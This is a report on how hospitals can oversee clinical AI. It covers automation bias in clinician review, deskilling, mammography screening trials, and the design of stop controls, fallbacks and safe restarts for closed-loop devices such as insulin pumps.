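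There is also evidence that doctors in ordinary practice do not simply copy the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the researchers had not planted any errors, so the comparison cannot show how many the physicians would have caught.

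### Primary-care doctors checking drafted messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published the experiment closest to everyday review, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises its design. Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all.

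Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty AI-drafted messages. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed that omission. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

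Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that asks its reviewers about the quality of AI drafts may therefore get favourable answers from people who have missed most of the errors. The study was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients they know. But more than one draft in five was wrong, and the researchers suggest that vigilance falls when most drafts are sound, so doctors might do worse where errors are rarer.

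### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for months may become worse at noticing what it misses. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced software to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies (reviewed in detail in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

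Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The patient groups before and after differed in sex ratio and sedation rate, and although the researchers adjusted for such differences, others may remain. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Lost skill and changed habits would have the same effect on a patient examined while the software is down.

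Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), explain that airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions are easy, and that EU rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. The paper proposes a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians, and unannounced breaks from AI to check that staff can manage without it. It also suggests withholding AI from trainees until they reach basic competence, because they may otherwise never acquire the skill.

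If the AI is good, patients lose its benefit when doctors practise without it. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital can avoid part of this loss by having doctors practise on recorded examinations with known findings, although a recording does not test how well a doctor handles the colonoscope.

### The case against depending on review

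Several authors conclude that clinician review is a weak safeguard. The law professor W. Nicholson Price argues that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Better education will fill some gaps in knowledge, but Price expects automation bias to persist. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object in the BMJ that current policy makes clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see, when patient care already stretches their attention to its limits.

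The Lancet Viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which Pakenham-Walsh summarises, adds that a single reviewer cannot see some harms. If a system works worse for older women from one ethnic minority, each doctor may meet only a few of them, and every error looks like an isolated mistake. A single reviewer cannot see poor overall performance either. Staff who used the first Epic Sepsis Model saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not have calculated at the bedside how many septic patients it missed. The Viewpoint also points out that many poorer countries have too few clinicians for continuous review.

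The critics propose different remedies. Price would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined tasks in the short term. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that nobody will correct their errors, with experts auditing random samples after release. Abulibdeh and colleagues would give affected communities the power to suspend harmful systems.

The experiments support the critics' account of the problem, at least where a busy clinician has to approve fluent text. Price's long-term solution needs more caution. A reviewer who catches a third of serious errors is a poor safeguard, but removing her lets that third through as well, unless the software has improved enough to compensate. Testing the software without a reviewer is valuable whether or not the hospital keeps her, because it shows how much she is being asked to catch.

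### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence that a planned division of labour between people and AI can work. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, half the women had this standard double reading. For the other half, AI highlighted suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That means 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the measured 44% fall in workload.

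The radiologists found more cancers with this arrangement, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

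ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. It does show that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than the 20% the researchers had set as their limit, and it achieved this with little more than half the reading. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

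The results of MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may well have missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, but AI-supported screening still found more cancers than two unaided readers did. It probably helped that the task was narrow, that a radiologist could check a highlighted area by looking at it, and that the second reader's time went to the women most likely to have cancer. Sánchez also hypothesizes that the difference between imaging and open-ended diagnosis comes from how easily a clinician can check the output. A doctor approving a discharge summary written by AI has none of these advantages unless someone designs the review to provide them.

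### Own judgement first or AI first

Clinicians who form their own view before they see the AI's output have something to compare it with, but trials have not yet shown that this makes them more accurate. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a customised version of GPT. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90%, so most of its advice was good, and the trial is weak evidence about which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

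German breast screening has used a mixed order on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied more than 460,000 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. When the AI rated an image highly suspicious, it raised an alert only after the radiologist had read the image and found nothing. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

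For images that looked harmless, the same software showed the label "normal" before the radiologist had read them. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on these images, compared with 30 seconds on images without a label. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the software calculated the label but nobody saw it, radiologists found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The label may have made radiologists less watchful. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Overall, the AI group still had the higher detection rate.

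It seems reasonable to ask for the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's output where a missed finding could be serious and a first reading is quick. This also records every case in which the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which a hospital cannot reconstruct if clinicians always see the AI's output first. Asking doctors to write their own reply before seeing an AI-drafted message makes no sense, because they would no longer need the draft. The system could instead show the doctor only the patient's message and ask how urgent it is before revealing the draft. That might have helped with the diabetic child, but it would need testing.

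### Showing uncertainty and sources

A reviewer cannot examine every output equally closely, so it helps to know which are most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating produced by three language models from different families.

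The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the signals may recover about half of the loss. This is only a rough comparison, because the trials used different models and the later one had no group with error-free advice. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, because the reviewer then sees a green light beside a wrong recommendation. A hospital should check how often this happens before it displays the light.

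Software can also withhold an output that is probably unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians from nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Hiding unreliable predictions reduced the damage from wrong advice overall, but clinicians more often failed to recognise or treat a condition the patient had (a false negative). Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The software should therefore display the reason for withholding a prediction, and evaluations should count missed conditions separately from false alarms.

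Explaining an AI's recommendation does not necessarily help clinicians catch its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that most such explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. These explanations can make an output more convincing without helping anyone judge whether it is right.

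Links to sources are more promising because they make checking faster. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If an AI-drafted discharge summary lists a 5 mg dose of a drug, one click should open the prescription. Links don't help reviewers find facts missing from the draft. To catch these omissions, the software could compare the draft with a fixed list, such as every medication changed during the stay, and show the reviewer any missing items.

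### Requiring a reason

Many systems ask clinicians to explain an override but let them accept an output with one click. This makes agreement the easier choice, as in the thyroid example. Allan Tucker, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, says agreeing with the AI can also seem less risky to a clinician who might later have to defend overruling it.

Sánchez recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that they give a reason other than that the system produced it. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch has also suggested that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments described here tested neither. Clinicians can easily fill a compulsory text box with "agree" or "clinical judgement", and completing it leaves them less time for the patient's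 record.

A hospital can limit the burden on reviewers by asking them for a reason only when a mistake could cause serious harm. In those cases, reviewers should give a reason for accepting the AI's recommendation as well as for rejecting it. The question should require them to check the evidence. For example, "Which finding supports this dose?" is harder to answer without opening the record than "Do you agree?"

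### Limiting the volume

The effort needed for review is easy to underestimate because each check is short. Suppose a hospital group's software drafts 1,000 messages a day. At 30 seconds per draft, reviewing them takes eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error and the reviewers catch 40% of these, slightly more than the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues did, 12 of the 20 serious errors still reach patients every day.

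If 25 doctors share this work, each reviews 40 drafts a day, which takes 20 minutes. In a five-day week, each doctor sees 200 drafts, including four with a serious error, and catches fewer than two of them. Thirty seconds per draft is also optimistic, because a doctor who opens the patient's record to check a dose may need two minutes. At that pace, the 1,000 drafts take more than 33 hours.

The table shows how these figures change if the hospital alters one thing at a time. The last row assumes that software can pick out the riskiest tenth of the drafts and that these contain 70% of the serious errors.

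| Arrangement | Serious errors reaching patients per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every draft | 12 | 8 h 20 min |
| No review | 20 | None |
| Software makes half as many errors | 6 | 8 h 20 min |
| Drafts only for the 200 messages that need a reply | 2.4 | 1 h 40 min |
| Second reviewer for every draft | 7.2 | 16 h 40 min |
| Second reviewer for the riskiest 100 drafts | 8.6 | 9 h 10 min |

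Better software helps less than the table suggests if reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer. If the number of errors halved but reviewers caught 20% of them instead of 40%, eight errors would still reach patients.

Cutting unnecessary drafts has the largest effect. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that never received one, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. A hospital could restrict drafting to messages that need an answer and to topics on which the drafts have proved reliable. Staff could then use some of the time saved to check each remaining draft more carefully.

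The hospital should also check whether AI drafting saves any time after counting the time spent on review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. If doctors aren't saving time, the hospital is accepting the risk of missed errors for very little benefit.

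### Second readers

The table's figure for a second reviewer, 7.2 errors, assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, but in practice they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose ten of the 20 daily errors are easy, with each reviewer catching 70%, and ten are hard, with each catching 10%. One reviewer still catches 40% overall. With two reviewers, about one easy error and eight hard ones reach patients each day, only about three fewer than with one reviewer. A second reviewer is more useful when they have different information. For example, a pharmacist could check the medication list without seeing the draft's summary of it.

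AI can also serve as the second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. The study also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that examinations above a certain risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. The AI's mistakes therefore could not influence the radiologists before the discussion.

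Another arrangement calls in a second doctor only when the first one disagrees with the AI. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine it using an invented patient of 75 with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who knows that the patient is stable and worried about bleeding after a bad experience with such drugs, prefers close monitoring. Pozzi and colleagues argue that neither side is necessarily wrong, and that the first step should be to find out what the disagreement is about. A second doctor who receives only the scan and the two recommendations would lack the most important information, which is that the patient is stable and worried about bleeding.

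If a second doctor is called only when the first disagrees with the AI, errors can also go unnoticed when automation bias leads the first doctor to accept a wrong recommendation. The rule works best if the first doctor records an opinion before seeing the AI's. Even then, the hospital needs to review a sample of cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer and the system together

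A hospital can measure how often its staff catch errors by planting some among the outputs they review. This tests the reviewer, the software and the working conditions together. A hospital cannot predict the result from accuracy figures for the software alone. Override rates are useful as a warning sign, but they do not show whether the overrides were right.

The test is safest in a simulation with invented patients, which is what Ong and colleagues have in mind when they propose scenarios in which the AI fails. But people who know that they are in a test look harder. To learn what happens on a busy afternoon, the hospital has to plant errors in the normal queue, with some precautions:

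1. Take the errors from the hazard log, the silent trial and past incidents, and include omissions as well as false statements.
2. Attach them to invented patients, so that no real patient is waiting for the reply and no faulty draft can enter a real record.
3. Keep them rare, so that reviewers do not become more careful than usual.
4. Have the software block every planted draft from leaving the hospital, and show the reviewer the error immediately after the decision.
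5. Also count the correct drafts that reviewers changed for the worse.
6. Tell staff in advance that tests will take place, but not when, and do not use individual results for discipline.

The more errors a hospital plants, the more precisely it can estimate the share its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch eight of 20, the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. If five of a hospital's 1,000 daily drafts each contain a planted error, it needs 20 working days to reach 100.

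The catch rate for planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors nobody noticed. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of planted errors and find eight real serious errors a day. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there are about 20 a day, and 12 reach patients. If the planted errors are easier to spot, this estimate is too low. For example, if reviewers catch only 20% of real errors, finding eight a day would mean there are 40, with 32 reaching patients. A hospital should therefore have someone carefully re-examine a random sample of approved drafts and compare the errors found with the estimate.

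For comparison, some clinicians should handle similar cases without AI. If doctors writing their own replies overlook the signs of ketoacidosis as often as doctors who edit AI drafts, the draft is not the cause, and a warning system for urgent messages would help both groups. If they overlook them less often, the draft is making care worse for these patients, even if it saves time on other patients.

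Before the test begins, the hospital should decide what share of errors reviewers must catch and plan to break the results down by type of error. Reviewers might catch 90% of wrong doses but only 10% of missing warnings. The average of 50% would hide that review is adequate for prescription questions and nearly useless for messages about new symptoms. The software should then pass the symptom messages to a clinician without a draft.

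## Building the stop control and the fallback

Since reviewers miss some errors, someone must be able to stop a system when those errors begin to harm patients. The designer of the stop control has to decide who takes over the software's work and what happens to a patient whose treatment it was running.

Suppose an intensive care unit uses software to control its patients' insulin drips. A sensor measures each patient's blood sugar, and every five minutes the software calculates a new rate and sends it to the pump. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a dangerous level within an hour, while too little lets it rise, which usually causes harm more slowly.

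### Specifying four levels of stopping

*Safety of AI in Real World Clinical Care*, which summarises advice published in the medical journal JAMA, recommends that hospitals authorise certain staff to disable AI at any time if it has an urgent malfunction, and give them clear instructions for doing so. For the insulin software, those instructions might look like this.

| | One output | One patient | One ward or hospital | All users |
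|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it | Any nurse or doctor treating the patient | The same people | The nurse in charge of the ward; for the whole hospital, the on-call clinical lead | The maker's on-call safety officer |
| How fast it must act | Before the pump changes its rate | Within seconds, at the pump itself | Within two minutes | Within 15 minutes; the maker phones any hospital that has not confirmed |
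| Orders and alerts already sent | The pump discards the rejected rate, and the nurse keeps the current one or enters another | The pump discards waiting changes and moves to the patient's preset rate | The same for every patient; staff get a list of open orders and unanswered alerts | The same at every hospital |
| Whom to tell | The doctor, if the rejected change was large | The doctor and the next shift | Every nurse with an affected patient, the pharmacy and the maker | Every hospital's named contact, and the regulator where the law requires it |
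| What the log records | The rejected rate, its replacement and the person | Also the time, recent doses and recent blood sugar readings | Also when each pump confirmed the stop | Also the software version and which hospitals confirmed |
| Who may restart it | No restart needed; the next calculation follows in five minutes | The patient's doctor | The clinical owner and the technical owner together | The maker lifts the stop, then each hospital decides for itself |

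Staff should be able to stop the system with one press of the bedside control and give the reason later. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a paper on systems that regulate blood pressure with drugs, counts both obvious failures and vaguer ones as grounds for taking over. If the pressure stays off target, for example, the cause may be the patient's illness or a technical fault. A nurse can't always tell which, and shouldn't have to find out before stopping the system.

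Halting the insulin software does not cancel orders or remove alerts it has already sent, such as a rate change waiting in the pump's queue or a warning on a nurse's phone. The stop should cancel orders that change treatment but keep those that only gather information, such as a blood test due at four in the morning. It is safer to leave alerts visible, marked as coming from a system that has since stopped, than to delete them, because one may be a correct warning that a patient's blood sugar is falling.

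Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a premature restart. In the Duke University white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that every tool, including tools supplied by vendors, have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology. It is reasonable to require both owners to agree to a restart, but not to a stop, because one of them may be unreachable when the tool needs to be stopped.

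A needless stop is most disruptive when it applies to all users, because it would push hundreds of hospitals into manual work at the same moment. The maker should therefore also be able to block use on new patients while leaving current treatments running during its investigation. This milder option suits a fault that affects only the first hours of treatment, but it would be the wrong choice if the software were already giving overdoses.

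### Why "off" is not always safe

The insulin software is part of a closed-loop device, which measures something in the patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment in response. The most familiar examples are the automated insulin delivery systems that people with diabetes wear. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a small pump delivers it.

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. If the pump stops, their blood sugar rises, and within hours they can develop ketoacidosis. When the sensor fails, the usual safe state is therefore a background rate that the patient and doctor chose in advance. The pump keeps delivering insulin but no longer adapts to meals or exercise.

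For other treatments, stopping completely is safer. *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for closed-loop controllers, gives the example of equipment that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's breathing slows or blood oxygen falls too far. The patient may be in pain for a while, but more of the drug could stop their breathing. Under the standard, this equipment is a closed-loop controller only if it also restarts the infusion when the readings recover.

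Choosing the preset rate is difficult because the right choice depends on why the software stopped. The pump could hold the last rate the software calculated, which is sensible if the sensor has just fallen off and the earlier readings were sound. But if someone stopped the software because its calculations were wrong, the pump should not use that rate. A rate that a doctor entered the previous evening does not depend on the faulty calculation, but it may no longer suit the patient. One solution is for the pump to hold a recent rate for a limited time after a lost signal, and to use the doctor's rate after a manual stop until a nurse enters a new one. The doctor then has to review that rate every day to keep it current.

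Good automatic control can also hide how ill a patient is. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns that a device may keep a reading stable by changing the treatment, so that no alarm sounds while the patient gets worse. For example, a system might keep a patient's blood pressure steady overnight by tripling the dose of a drug. If the system then stops and returns to the previous evening's dose, the pressure collapses, and a nurse who has seen only a steady pressure on the chart has no reason to expect it. The nurse needs to see the rising dose as well as the pressure.

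### What IEC 60601-1-10 and the FDA ask for

The standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. According to iTeh Standards' *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), it applies to adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler ones, so a controller that learned from data is not exempt. The 2020 amendment requires the maker to describe every mode of operation and to study how the response to treatment varies between patients and within one patient. The equipment must be able to log the target value, the controller's output, the measured value and any other patient data the controller uses. Without the full log, an investigator could see that a patient received too much insulin but not whether the sensor or the calculation was at fault.

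The FDA's guidance recommends following the standard and adds detail on stopping. It is not binding, and it gives few specific recommendations on machine learning. Its main points on fallback are still a good specification for AI that controls a treatment:

- The device detects unsafe conditions and has a defined fallback mode for them.
- In that mode, nothing hinders the user from taking over treatment safely.
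- The design allows for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls.
- The device tells the user why it changed mode, which mode it is in now, and how much of the drug it has delivered.
- The maker tests whether users can carry out the tasks that the fallback leaves to them.

In the guidance's example, a device that delivers a drug loses its sensor, notifies the user and continues at a predetermined rate. Someone still has to hear the notification. The companion standard on alarms, IEC 60601-1-8 (IEC, 2020), requires makers to set an alarm's priority through risk analysis, and distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only provide information. A message to a doctor's private phone is normally just information, so a hospital should not rely on it to alert staff that insulin control has stopped.

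Both documents define a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops because it has detected a fault. This leaves a gap for AI. A device can easily detect a disconnected sensor, but a model that calculates a plausible but wrong dose from good data may not trigger any fallback, because every component is working. The designer can limit the damage with fixed constraints outside the model. The FDA suggests limits on the delivery rate, on how fast that rate may change, and on the total amount delivered, including what the body has not yet responded to. A person still has to catch errors within those limits, so even a device with an excellent automatic fallback needs a manual stop.

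### Insulin pumps that stopped because of a faulty alarm

In 2025, two recalls of insulin pumps made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care showed that a stop meant to protect patients can injure them. The company's pumps can adjust insulin automatically, but the faults were in their self-checks and wiring, not in the dosing algorithm.

The Tandem Mobi is a small insulin pump that alerts its user by sound and vibration. Its software monitors the electric current through the vibration motor and signals a malfunction if the current is out of range. Some versions of the software could report a motor fault that did not exist. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and became unusable, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025). It also disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app, so users could no longer get glucose readings through the pump or the app when their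 blood sugar was likely to rise. By 4 November 2025 the company had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, and MedTech Dive reports that it covered more than 17,700 pumps.

A larger problem affected the older t:slim X2, in which faulty speaker wiring could trigger a similar shutdown. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists 59 injuries and no deaths. Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) counted 700 confirmed adverse events, presumably a wider category. These figures don't give a reliable rate because they depend on user reports.

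Stopping a pump that can't sound an alarm guarantees the loss of insulin that the alarm was supposed to prevent. The argument for stopping it is that a user with a blocked tube may otherwise go for hours without insulin and not know it. But the Mobi could still make a sound, so it would have been better to continue delivering insulin at the preset rate and warn the user audibly that the vibration motor might be broken.

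Patients had to provide the remaining fallback themselves. Tandem told users to switch to a backup delivery method, such as an insulin pen, and to check their blood sugar regularly. This works for someone who is awake and has a pen within reach. Tandem also advised t:slim X2 users with Dexcom sensors to run the sensor's own app as a second source of alerts. This is sound advice for hospitals too, where staff should get the readings they need after a stop by a route that the stop does not cut.

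### The time budget

A stop control protects the patient only if the whole response is faster than the harm:

detection + decision + propagation + manual takeover < time to harm

Detection lasts from the first wrong dose until a person notices it or an alarm sounds. Decision ends when someone presses stop, and propagation ends when the last affected pump has changed its rate. Takeover ends when a nurse is treating the patient by hand. The time to harm also starts with the first wrong dose, so much of it may have passed before the alarm sounds.

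In a hypothetical intensive care case, the software begins to give one patient too much insulin, which would cause serious harm after 60 minutes.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detection: an alarm reports rapidly falling blood sugar | 10 |
| Decision: the nurse checks the patient and presses stop | 5 |
| Propagation: the pump moves to its preset rate | 2 |
| Manual takeover: the nurse measures the sugar, gives glucose and sets a new rate | 10 |
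| Total | 27 |

This leaves 33 minutes to spare. The calculation should include the time needed for takeover because stopping the insulin alone does not raise the patient's blood sugar quickly enough.

The spare time shrinks if the fault affects many patients. Suppose it affects 20 at once, and five nurses are free to take over, each needing ten minutes per patient. Takeover then takes 40 minutes to reach and finish the last patient, and the total rises to 57 minutes. With four nurses the total is 67 minutes, and some patients come to harm even though the button worked. A faster button could save at most two minutes. The hospital would gain more from a list that puts the patients with the lowest blood sugar first, and from knowing in advance which other wards can send nurses.

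The time budget also fails if detection is slow. If the sensor reads too high, the falling-sugar alarm stays silent, and only a separate blood test can reveal the error. With hourly tests, detection alone can take the full 60 minutes. A person then cannot stop the overdose in time, so the maker has to prevent it with a fixed limit on the dose, or the hospital has to test more often. The hospital should therefore calculate the budget with slow but realistic times, such as those of a night shift, instead of averages.

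Stopping a system can harm the patient sooner than the error that prompted the stop. Some drugs that raise blood pressure wear off within minutes. If a system controlling such a drug simply switched off, a nurse who needed ten minutes to take over could be too late, even if the original error would have taken an hour to do harm. Continuing the drug at a preset rate gives the nurse time to take over.

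The budget is very different for a risk score. In a hypothetical hospital with 25 septic patients a week, the score normally flags 15 of them in time, but only ten after a change in the laboratory. Nobody at the bedside can see the decline. If the hospital reviews the figures every eight weeks, up to 40 patients may go without an alert they would otherwise have had. Reviewing every four weeks would halve that number, while switching the score off in two minutes instead of two days would barely change it.

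Switching off the weakened score also removes the alerts for the ten patients it still flags each week. It may be better to keep the score running while nurses screen every patient by hand, provided they know it has become less reliable. The hospital should decide this when it sets the thresholds for stopping.

### When the system runs on the vendor's servers

Many AI systems run on the vendor's computers and reach the hospital over the internet. If the connection fails, the equipment must enter the safe state automatically, because staff may not be watching. A common method is to give every command an expiry time. In the intensive care unit, each rate sent to the pump could expire after ten minutes. If no valid new rate had arrived by then, the pump would switch to the preset rate and sound an alarm. If the expiry time is too short, every brief network fault triggers the fallback and staff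 learn to ignore the alarm, but if it is too long, patients receive outdated doses.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* lists synchronised timestamps and confirmation of every message among the conditions for safe integration of software that controls blood pressure drugs. Command expiry times depend on both. If the vendor's clock is 15 minutes fast, the pump may treat an old command as a new one.

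The best place for the hospital's own stop is the point where its systems accept the agent's commands. The stop should not pass through the vendor's servers, which may be unreachable or the source of the problem. If an agent writes orders in the patient record, the hospital can disable the agent's account. The model may keep producing orders, but none of them will reach a patient. This method fails for an agent that phones patients directly from the vendor's servers. In that case, the hospital needs a stop on the vendor's side, a telephone number that someone answers at night, and a response time written into the contract.

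The fallback can fail together with the system it replaces. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide for outages of electronic health records, recommends paper forms for key functions and a way of communicating that does not depend on the failed computers. If a hospital keeps its manual insulin protocol only on the intranet, staff cannot open it during a network failure. ONC also counts an unacceptably slow system as an outage. This rule is useful for AI because staff may wait several minutes for a delayed result, but would start work by hand at once if the screen were blank.

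### Rolling back to an earlier version

If an update caused the fault, the hospital may be able to return to the previous version and avoid a long period of manual work. This works only if someone has kept everything that belonged to that version, including the alert threshold, the settings and the format of the input data. An old model built for blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre will give badly wrong results if the laboratory has since switched to millimoles per litre.

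An earlier version may also have faults that nobody has found yet. In February 2025 Tandem began warning users of version 7.9 of its pump software. According to the FDA, a change in the software's design meant that it could misjudge glucose trends after a gap in the sensor data and deliver too much or too little insulin. Going back to version 7.7 could have exposed users to a different fault. Eight months after the warning began, 7.7.0.1 was among the Mobi versions recalled because they could falsely detect a motor fault and stop the pump.

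Updating to a newer version is not guaranteed to fix a fault either. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app linked to drained pump batteries and issued an update. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7* reports that the company then warned users that batteries might still run down after the update, and released another version 11 days later. A hospital should therefore test whichever version it installs, old or new, before it controls anyone's treatment. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that makers supply a procedure for checking all modes and safety features after an update, and hospitals can use the same procedure after a rollback.

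When software runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may have no earlier version to return to and may not know that the version has changed. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require vendors to highlight changes that could affect patient safety. For high-risk systems, the contract should also require the vendor to keep the previous version available until the hospital has approved the new one. Vendors may resist, since running two versions costs money and the old one may have security flaws. If the vendor refuses, the manual method is the only fallback, and the hospital should have enough staff to use it.

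### Restarting safely

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, is the best-known example of the danger of easy restarts. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three of them died. Earlier models had physical interlocks that prevented such overdoses, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described one of the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents in their 1993 investigation. In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the machine paused during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain the message, and the screen suggested that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator, who was used to frequent harmless pauses, pressed a single key to resume, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose. She could not see or hear him because the video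 monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. The machine had stopped in time to prevent the second overdose, but the single-key restart undid that protection.

For the insulin software, a safer restart might follow these steps:

1. The technical owner finds the cause, or at least shows that the conditions that led to the fault no longer exist.
2. The team runs the software on the readings that produced the wrong doses, and on a standard set of cases, with no patient connected.
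3. The technical owner clears the queue, so that no rate calculated before the stop reaches a pump afterwards.
4. Nurses enter all the insulin and glucose they gave by hand.
5. The clinical owner restarts one patient with a nurse at the bedside, then a few more, then the ward.

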